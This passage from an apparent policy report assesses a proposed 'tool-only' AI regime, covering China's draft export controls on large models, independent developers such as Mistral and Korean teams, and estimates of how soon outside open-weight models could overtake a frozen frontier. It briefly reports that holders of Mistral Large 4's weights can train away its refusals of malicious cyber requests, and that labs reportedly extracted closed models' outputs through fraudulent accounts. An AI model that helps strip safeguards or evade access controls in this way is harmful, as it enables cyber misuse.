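The first is that the government wants to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk puts the large-model entry among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies. This aim is compatible with easy licences for publication, because a laboratory that publishes weights usually keeps its training data and code, and the entry covers source code and training methods as well as weights. If protecting technology is the main aim, China will probably keep releasing weights and guard the knowledge of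 how to make them.

The ministry's spokesperson gave security as the reason, citing the need to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Several entries fit this aim closely, especially the ban on AI that can write and adapt malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The large-model entry fits it less well, because a model's size and rank do not show how dangerous it is, and the ministry has not described any safety test for an automatic licence.

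Security concerns could still stop a major release. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, not to prohibited ones. If officials decided that a general model was good enough at attacking computer systems to fall under the malicious-code prohibition, its developer could not use an automatic licence. It is unclear whether they would read the entry that way. This may be the draft's most important open question for a tool-only regime, because that reading could make an otherwise permissive system block the most dangerous releases.

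The third explanation is leverage over other countries. In recent years China has mostly used the catalogue for technologies in which it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing and battery materials. In 2020 it added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, presents the new draft as a counterattack against American restrictions on AI chips. The ministry denies targeting any country.

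China's mineral exports show how it can use export controls as leverage. After suspending some controls on sales of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States for a year, it extended the suspension in November 2026 by only two months, as Global Times reported in *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Short extensions let China keep threatening to restore the controls. Open weights give it less leverage, because it cannot release them to everyone except Americans or withdraw models that people have already downloaded. It could only threaten to withhold the next generation of models. That threat would worry foreign businesses that build on Chinese models, such as the Indian companies that *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes as facing uncertainty over future releases.

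The three motives can coexist. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, and a licensing system can serve both aims while giving diplomats something to bargain with. On the evidence so far, the draft looks most like an attempt to keep training know-how in China and gain the power to stop particular releases later. Laboratories will therefore probably keep releasing open weights in the near term. That forecast depends heavily on the automatic licences, which officials could narrow without changing any of the three tests.

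### Stopping or continuing without a treaty

China could stop publishing its strongest weights for any of these reasons without joining a tool-only regime, accepting inspectors or limiting its own training. Its companies could keep building general AI, using it at home and selling access abroad through APIs, which the draft does not restrict. Members would gain something, because they could block those services. But they would still face an outside state that has the systems they gave up, and they might know less about those systems because they could not test unpublished weights directly.

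A Chinese ministry that had refused licences for open releases could also begin granting them whenever relations with Washington or the needs of China's laboratories changed, and it would not have to warn other countries. Finke's proposed treaty, by contrast, would give members four months' notice before a state withdrew. Without such notice, members that had relaxed their own defences could face a powerful public model within days. A regime should therefore not count China as a participant merely because it restricts exports.

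The government could also license every release. Each upload would then comply with Chinese law, but people in every member state could download a forbidden model. Members would have no legal ground for complaint, because China had promised them nothing. If China chose to cooperate, officials could use the same system to learn which laboratories planned to publish, and could replace the automatic licence with a real assessment for models above the threshold the members had agreed.

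The first open release of a very large model under the final rules will be the best evidence of which course the government has taken. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. If the ministry clears K3's successor as quickly, members should plan on continued releases. A delay of several months or an API-only launch would suggest that the licence has become a barrier, although a single case could also reflect the company's wish to earn more from its model.

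## Counting the developers outside the United States and China

If Washington and Beijing both stopped the release of strong general models, developers in other countries could still publish theirs. In late 2026, France and South Korea clearly had such developers. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October, and four teams in a South Korean government programme published models in July. Switzerland, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, India and Singapore also have developers, but their models are weaker, and some are built on American or Chinese weights.

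### Four questions about independence

A government can call a model national even if a foreign company did most of the training. To judge whether a developer could carry on without the United States and China, a regime's designers should ask:

- Did the developer train the model from scratch, starting from random weights?
- If not, whose base model did it start from?
- Whose chips did it use?
- Who paid?

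A developer that only adapts foreign weights cannot get far beyond the last base model that someone else publishes. One that trains from scratch doesn't have this problem, but its chip supplier can limit the size of its next model, and the governments and investors that fund it might persuade it to stop.

The South Korean government has already enforced a test of this kind. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes a tournament the government announced in June 2025 to develop a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign laboratory. Contestants could copy foreign architectures but had to train every component themselves. After the first round, the government disqualified the internet company Naver because its entry used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. These encoders are networks that turn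 images or sound into a form the language model can use. Naver replied that it had developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time.

If that is true, Naver fails the Korean test but could still continue under a tool-only regime. The regime's designers should therefore care more about whether a developer could replace a foreign part of its model than about whether the model contains one.

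| Developer and model | Trained from scratch? | Foreign base | Chips | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Large 4 | Yes | None | NVIDIA, in its own European data centres | Investors including ASML and Samsung, plus debt |
| Motif, Motif 3 | Yes | None | 768 NVIDIA B200s | $17 million from investors; state support until August 2026 |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | Yes, under the programme's rules | None | NVIDIA, with state help | Company funds and state support |
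| Naver, first-round entry | Main model only | Qwen encoders | NVIDIA | Company funds and state support |

Every developer in the table depends on NVIDIA, an American company.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that they came out two days late, on 29 October. Mistral used the three weeks between preview and release for further training and for security tests with selected partners and state authorities.

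The company has not published the model's training compute, but we can estimate it roughly from the hardware. Mistral used 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen says training took about two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If Mistral achieved 20–40% of that speed, the run used between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is at least ten times the limit in the MIRI draft and no more than a fiftieth of Aguirre's cap. It is also close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese runs.

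Anyone may modify Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. The previous model, Large 3, had a standard open-source licence. The new restriction protects Mistral's income from hosting and would do little to stop a private user. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that compressed versions run on four to eight B200 or B300 chips.

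Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gave the preview of Large 4 a score of 38 on its general index and ranked it first among models from outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists at least five Chinese open models above it.

| Model | Country | Parameters, total (active) | Index score |
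|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2026, index version 4.3.2** | | | |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 1.0 trillion (42 billion) | 46 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 45 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | France | 1.05 trillion (49–52 billion) | 38 |
| **August 2026, index version 4.1.1** | | | |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | Not given | 47 |
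| Upstage Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 250 billion | 37 |
| SK Telecom A.X K2 | South Korea | Not given | 35 |
| LG K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 750 billion | 31 |

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Motif 3 scored 47 points in August, and Large 4 scored 38 on a newer version in October. Artificial Analysis still ranked Large 4 first outside the United States and China, which implies that Motif 3 did not score higher on the newer version.

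The general index also misses a strength that matters to a regime meant to limit misuse. On a test in which a model reproduces a real software vulnerability and then patches it, Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about zero because they refused the task. The result shows that a company outside the United States and China has published a model that will do this work, not that Large 4 is more capable than the other two. Mistral reports that the final version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but people who have the weights can train it to stop refusing.

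### South Korea's programme

The four Korean teams released their models in July, and in August the government eliminated Motif, whose model had the highest benchmark score. Judges also marked the teams on expert review and user testing, and Motif came last in both.

Motif shows how little money and hardware a developer needs. It has fewer than 30 staff and has raised $17 million. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million. When they wrote in September, they considered it the best open model from outside China. Motif used 768 B200 chips, which together draw less than two megawatts, a tiny fraction of what a leading American data centre draws.

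Korean rental prices give an idea of the compute involved. Renting 1,000 B200s for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to an official quoted in Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). At that price, $15 million pays for about four months on 768 chips. Running at the same 20–40% of full speed, those chips would perform roughly 4–7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final training run must have used less, because the cost includes experiments. A regime that monitors only the largest data centres would miss a developer like this.

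The Korean models were still well behind the leaders. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that Motif 3 trailed the best model in the world by 16 points in August, compared with a gap of 19 points in the first round. The programme aims to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models, as Nam reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Motif 3 reached about 75% of that performance on the index.

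LG has continued to improve its model. On 9 November it opened free API access to K-EXAONE 2.5, which scored 74.6 on a task-automation test, compared with 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. LG ran the test itself, so its result is weaker evidence than the independent index. Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization in pursuit of a “technology supergap”* (2026) reports that LG aims to complete a frontier-level model by January 2027.

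The government has also decided that its tournament is too small, so it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate frontier programme. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips, the rest would pay for training data, and private companies would match the investment. The programme should begin in March 2027, a month after the tournament's judges are due to choose two finalists (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

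### Weaker and adapted models elsewhere

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, using NVIDIA chips and public money. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023, and the Canadian company Cohere trains its own Command models.

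Other national models are adaptations of another developer's model. An Abu Dhabi university built K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Qwen, and AI Singapore built the fourth version of its SEA-LION models on Qwen and Google's Gemma. The Indian start-up Sarvam and the Japanese company Rakuten both based earlier models on Mistral's weights. Sarvam and the Abu Dhabi university have since trained models from scratch, so a regime should repeat the test with each major release.

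None of these developers had caught up by October 2026, since Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 above every other model from outside the United States and China. In August, even the lowest-scoring Korean model beat the main European and Canadian ones. But the MIRI draft would ban a training run the size of Apertus, so a regime with limits that low would need to bind these countries too.

### If both powers restrict and the others do not

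Suppose that in early 2027 the United States and China stop their developers from training or publishing stronger general models, but France and South Korea do not. Developers that adapt foreign weights could keep using those already public or switch to new ones from Mistral or a Korean team, so a single independent publisher could supply many of these developers. Few developers adapt Mistral's or Korean weights today. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the share of new derivatives built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. That share would probably recover if the stronger Chinese and American releases stopped.

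The size of the training runs that the independent developers could carry out depends on their chips. Mistral raised $830 million in debt in March 2026 to install 13,800 NVIDIA GB300s near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs. The Korean government is providing LG, SK Telecom and Upstage with about 1,000 B200s each in the second half of 2026. The estimates below assume that a developer uses all its chips for one training run, again at 20–40% of full speed.

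| Developer | Chips | Possible training compute in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 13,800 GB300s | 1–2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| LG, SK Telecom or Upstage | 1,000 B200s each | About 10²⁵ FLOP each |
| South Korea's frontier programme | 10,000 Vera Rubins, planned for 2027 | At least 10²⁶ FLOP |

Mistral could therefore train a model with about ten times the compute of Large 4 without buying another chip, if the Paris data centre is complete. It would need some of its chips to serve customers, so training would take longer. Operators typically expect data-centre chips to last five or six years, so even if the United States banned further sales on the day the restrictions began, Mistral could still train new models into the early 2030s, but it could not make them much larger.

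An embargo would hurt South Korea's plans more. The frontier programme's chips have not arrived, and the country has no substitute of its own. Kan and colleagues judge that the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI still trail NVIDIA in scale, software and availability. Korean teams could keep training models at roughly the scale of Large 4 on the B200s they already use. Motif is in a weaker position. The government supplied each team with 768 B200s in the first half of 2026, the same number Motif had, so Motif may have lost most of its hardware when it left the tournament. Kan and colleagues think it might have to move abroad to find money and chips, which could give another country a capable developer.

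Without an embargo, both countries could grow quickly. In July, South Korea announced $919 billion of investment to build 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Kan and colleagues expect the owners to sell much of this capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. If a tool-only regime stopped those companies from training larger models, Korean developers might be able to rent the unused chips. NVIDIA would also have a strong reason to look for buyers outside the regime. It already promotes national AI programmes because it does not want to depend on a few large American customers.

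Like the Chinese laboratories, these developers might publish less once their strongest competitors had stopped. Mistral says it is committed to open releases, but its new licence shows that it also wants to protect its hosting business. Korean contestants must open-source their technical components to receive state support. The Korean government could change that condition, so the regime could negotiate with it over the change.

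### Sovereignty as a reason to refuse

Officials and developers in these countries argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous because foreign governments can cut off access. Kan and colleagues point out that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and they expect access to the strongest American models to become more restricted. Foreign open weights remove only part of the risk, because a laboratory that publishes one model might not publish the next. In their view, a country can fully remove the risk only by training its own model and running it on its own chips.

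South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, used this argument when he announced the August results. He said countries were beginning to impose export controls in their own interest, which made a strong Korean model more urgent for national security and economic sovereignty. Mistral makes a similar case to its customers. Its executive Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that it is much harder to cut off a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet. That helps a company defending itself against a cyberattack, but it also means that nobody can withdraw the model to enforce a tool-only regime.

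A joint American and Chinese restriction would make this argument stronger. Third countries would see the two leading powers agree to withhold the most capable systems from everyone else while keeping the expertise to build them. The MIRI draft would add to the suspicion because those two powers would run the agreement it proposes. A French or Korean government that had spent billions to avoid depending on either power would have to let both inspect its laboratories.

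Fear of falling behind is a separate motive. At the groundbreaking of a 2.4-gigawatt data centre on 28 November, President Lee Jae-myung said that even a slight lag could leave a country permanently trying to catch up, while a small lead would open enormous opportunities, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *В Южной Корее построят гигантский ИИ-комплекс за 90 миллиардов долларов*. A verified halt by the leading developers would remove much of that danger, but it would also give South Korea its best chance of taking the lead. His reasoning could therefore support either joining the halt or speeding up.

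These countries could get much of what they want from national AI under a tool-only regime. Ministries can keep sensitive data in the country by running a fairly modest model on their own machines, and hospitals and factories often need narrow systems. The Korean government already plans to shift its tournament towards industrial and practical uses. Its separate frontier programme is harder to reconcile with such a regime because it is meant to compete with the leading general models. A regime with a high compute cap, such as Aguirre's, could let that programme train its first models, although his three-property test would still apply to them. The MIRI limits would require South Korea to abandon the programme.

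## Estimating how soon outside models would overtake a restricted frontier

If the members of a tool-only regime stopped building stronger general models, developers in outside states could continue until one of them published a model better than any that members may use. How long this takes depends on how far behind the outsiders start and how fast they improve without a leader to follow. Several organisations have measured the initial gap at between three and ten months. Nobody has measured how fast the outsiders would improve without a leader, so every estimate of the time to overtake includes a guess about that.

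### Measuring the distance

The lag is the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored as well. The gap is the difference in score between the best open and closed models at a given time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) examines GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. It scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had done 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 by then, so the lag was 3.4 months and the gap was 9 points. The gap matters more for a tool-only regime, because a developer trying to catch up with a leader that has stopped must close all of it.

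Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, with an average gap of 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. In Epoch's table, closed models' scores rose by about 17 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag would correspond to a gap of 5 points rather than 8. Closed models improve in jumps, so multiplying the average lag by the average pace does not reliably give the average gap.

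The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of two government institutes that have run their own tests, tested only cyber skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on tasks that test a single skill than on long simulated attacks. AISI cautions that its tests don't measure the lag in other capabilities. They also don't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

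The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests a wider range of skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

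Open models tend to do worse when the test questions are secret. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports a similar pattern in an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be tailoring their training to the tests, possibly without realising it.

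Part of the difference could come from poor hosting. *How far behind are open models* warns that outside companies may run an open model badly, which would make it look weaker on private tests. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Zhipu's published scores.

Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cyber capabilities. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model matched a closed model from five months earlier on one kind of cyber task. That gap is only a month or two shorter than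 Epoch's estimate. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, the other leading Chinese model of the summer, performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest American models.

For planning, four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on public tests, and eight months is a better guess for work that differs from those tests. Assuming a lag of more than eight months for cyber skills would be risky.

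### Why Chinese founders say two years

According to Cheung and Wang, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave investors a much longer estimate, saying that China was two years behind because it had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had said in January that the gap in performance and compute might not have narrowed at all. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

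Liang's two-year figure does not fit the scores of released models. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, a model two years behind GPT-5.5 Pro would score 30 points lower, at 129, about the same as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in the same week as GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 152.

The figure makes more sense as a measure of resources. China would need twenty times its current compute to match what the United States has now, which would take two years if its supply grew about 4.5-fold each year. A company can be two years behind in hardware but four months behind in test scores if matching an existing model takes much less compute than developing it did. The follower already knows which methods work, so it can skip most of the experiments that failed for the leader.

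Founders may also be comparing themselves with models that the public cannot use. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. He thinks it very likely that both have far better models internally. If they test a model for three months before release, a four-month lag between public releases means that Zhipu is seven months behind their internal models. Lambert also expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower than its American rivals, and Zhipu's flagship models cannot process images.

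The speakers also had reasons to give pessimistic or optimistic figures. Liang was talking to investors, whose money could buy more chips. Tang sounded much more confident in June, after the release of GLM-5.2. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

### How much outsiders borrow

Chinese laboratories have stayed this close while American ones sold access to better models, published research and showed which ideas work. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open model's score on Artificial Analysis's index quadrupled in the 18 months to January 2026. We cannot infer from that growth how fast the same laboratories would improve with no one ahead of them.

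Distillation is the most disputed form of borrowing. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. If the investigations are sound, they are good evidence of large-scale distillation, but they do not show how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. The committees also want Congress to act against China, which is a reason to read their conclusion cautiously.

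Claims about particular models are weaker. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond, and the claim remains unproven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks. That might be true if American models refuse to produce the examples a student model would need. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

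Lambert thinks distillation matters less than quick releases, skilled staff and efficient use of compute. Zhipu says that it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training, using more compute and more varied tasks. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Lambert points out that a laboratory cannot copy those environments, or the systems that run them at scale, from another model's answers.

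Lambert's account still has Chinese laboratories borrowing from American sources. American data companies reportedly sell them training environments, perhaps the same environments that American laboratories use, though Lambert says the scale is very uncertain. He also mentions recent research showing simple ways to extract a closed model's reasoning, which a Chinese laboratory could use at scale. A tool-only regime could therefore slow outsiders by closing several channels, even if distillation matters less than the House committees believe.

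Training compute offers a rough check on both accounts. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. The two models' scores were only 2 points apart. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues' cited estimate has it, ordinary progress over those months would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7, leaving a further factor of nearly seven unexplained.

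Moonshot could have achieved the rest through better engineering, distillation, training aimed at the tests, or some combination. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true factor may be much smaller. The comparison suggests that followers need far fewer resources than leaders, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from skill, which followers would keep after a halt, and how much from copying.

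Open developers have also taken very different amounts of time to catch up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they took more than a year to match GPT-4. But after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek took only four months to publish a capable reasoning model, R1, although R1 did not fully catch up. A laboratory can commit its chips to an approach with much more confidence once a rival has shown that it works. Outsiders would lose this help as soon as members stopped advancing the frontier, whether or not distillation continued.

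### The catch-up time on Epoch's index

Suppose members stop improving their general models but keep using the ones they have. If the leaders had been gaining 15 points a year and outsiders continue alone at a fraction f of that pace, outsiders will close a gap of G points in G / (15f) years. A four-month lag at the leaders' former pace is a gap of 5 points. At half that pace, outsiders gain 7.5 points a year and close the gap in eight months, while at a quarter of it they take sixteen months.

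| Starting gap | Full pace | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (four-month lag) | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 points (average gap that Epoch measured) | 6 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 10 points (eight-month lag) | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The full-pace column is probably closer to the truth if Lambert is right that Chinese laboratories mostly rely on their own skill, but even a quarter may be too high if the House committees are right. The evidence is inconclusive, so a cautious designer should assume that outsiders could catch up within a year.

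The slower columns also assume that borrowing ends on the day members stop, but it would continue if members kept selling access to their existing general models. Outsiders could keep distilling those models until they had almost caught up, and might close the 5-point gap at nearly full speed, in about four months. To slow them earlier, members would have to withdraw the models or prevent foreign laboratories from copying them.

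Distillation becomes much less useful once outsiders catch up, because they can learn little more from the old models. Members worried about a capability above their own frontier therefore have more time than the table shows. If the danger begins 10 points above the frozen frontier, outsiders who start 5 points below it must gain 15 points, which takes two years at half pace and four at a quarter.

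A regime could also make its members give up models they already use. Aguirre's rules could require this for general models whose developers cannot meet his safety conditions. If members were left with systems weaker than the best Chinese open model, outsiders would be ahead from the first day.

### What the calculation leaves out

The estimate's most important omission is compute. The leaders gained 15 points a year while their supply of chips was growing quickly. Outsiders with few chips might sustain half that pace for some months and then slow down as each further gain required a larger training run, especially if members restricted the outsiders' chip supply. In that case the times in the table are too short. But the shortage might not slow them immediately, because Zhipu made GLM-5.3 much better than its predecessor without training a new base.

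Outside states could also speed up if researchers and firms moved there from member states, or if their governments spent far more because they saw a chance to take the lead. An estimate of their pace based on the period when American companies were ahead doesn't include either effect.

The starting gap could also be larger than the gap in public scores. If American companies had models three months ahead of their released ones and put them into use just before the halt, the gap would grow from 5 points to almost 9. Outsiders progressing at half pace would then need 14 months to catch up. But if the regime made companies shelve those models, outsiders would only have to match the released ones, and the gap would stay at 5 points.

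Outside models could trail the leaders on an overall index while matching them at the task that members fear most. A regime meant to prevent cyberattacks should therefore measure the lag on cyber tasks, and one concerned with autonomous agents should measure it on long, unsupervised work. The calculation also assumes a steady pace, but progress in a given skill can be sudden, as it was in the closed models' cyber results in April 2026.

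Members could try to learn the outsiders' real pace by testing each new open model after the halt, but they would need several releases to see a clear trend. Over six months, the best outside score would rise by 7.5 points at full pace and just under 4 at half pace. That difference is hard to detect when Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159. By the time the trend was clear, outsiders moving at full pace could already have caught up, and they could also have stronger unreleased models. Members would therefore need to decide in advance what to do if an outside model passes theirs.

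## Measuring how far Chinese open-weight models are already in use abroad

If an outside model overtook the ones that members allow, people who already used Chinese models could switch to it quickly. According to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to the AI model they choose. That figure covers only one service, and there is no direct count of foreign use as a whole, so designers of a regime have to estimate it from downloads, derivatives, OpenRouter traffic and company disclosures.

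### What Hugging Face downloads count

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main website for sharing open weights. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. *China is winning the open source AI race* (daily.dev) gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

In their ATOM Report, Lambert and Brand track only about 1,500 prominent language models. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

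A download here means a request for a model's files. Software companies often run automatic tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly, which inflates the count. But a company that downloads a large model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one download. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to 10 July 2025 but not after, so automated requests may explain some of the growth since then.

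For a tool-only regime, the worst problem with these figures is that they don't separate foreign use from Chinese use. They sort models by the developer's country, not the user's. Hugging Face finds that people typically use models most in the region where they were developed, so an unknown part of the 41% comes from users in China.

Alibaba's own total is even harder to interpret. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's models had more than three billion downloads in six months. China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, describes the same figure as a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope. Rai compares the three billion with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those figures cover only Hugging Face and only 2026, so the comparison exaggerates Alibaba's lead.

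### Why estimates of the Chinese share differ

Researchers at Stanford University put the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 17.1%, less than half of Hugging Face's figure. Stanford's estimate covers a year that ended in August 2025, soon after Chinese models took the lead, while Hugging Face's includes six more months of rapid growth.

They also divide by different totals. Stanford counted all downloads, including those of models from individuals and groups with no clear country, which make up about half of the site's all-time downloads. Hugging Face must have left out many of these models or assigned them to countries, because it says independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, and adding that to the Chinese and American shares would give more than 116%.

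If half of the downloads in Stanford's total had no clear country, leaving them out would raise the Chinese share from 17.1% to about 34%, and the later period could account for the remaining seven percentage points. This rough reconstruction suggests that the choice of total matters more than the choice of year.

| Chinese share | Period | Downloads counted |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1% (Stanford) | Year to August 2025 | All models |
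| 41% (Hugging Face) | Year to February 2026 | Probably excludes many models with no clear country |
| Over 45% (Praas and colleagues) | 2025 | Models in the first year after their release |
| 62% (from Lambert and Brand's data) | Year to March 2026 | Prominent American, Chinese and European language models |

The third estimate comes from Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who left out older models. The last comes from twelve months of growth in Lambert and Brand's totals: about 1.05 billion downloads for Chinese models, 546 million for American ones and 98 million for European ones. This estimate covers almost the same year as the 41% figure, so nearly all of the difference between the two comes from which models they include.

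### Small tools and large general models

In August 2026, Hugging Face published a second analysis, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of the site's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022.

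One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that it accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July. It is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find sentences with similar meanings. It does one job and cannot act on its own, so a tool-only regime would have no reason to restrict it.

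A country's share of all downloads is therefore a poor measure of who supplies general AI. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists of the most downloaded models in each size class are more useful. Among the top ten models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, Chinese models had only 25% of downloads, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nearly half. Among the top ten above 250 billion, Chinese models had 79%. The strongest general models are usually in this largest class, so a regime would interfere most with downloads where Chinese developers dominate.

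American companies also build some of the models they publish on Chinese ones. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 used a Chinese model as their base.

### Counting derivatives

Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models on its platform in an August analysis quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and developers were adding about 200 a day. In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the Qwen name. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

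Many of these are the same model in a different file format. Hugging Face found about 28,500 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. A conversion adds no capability, but it makes private use easier, and a regime might want to limit that use too.

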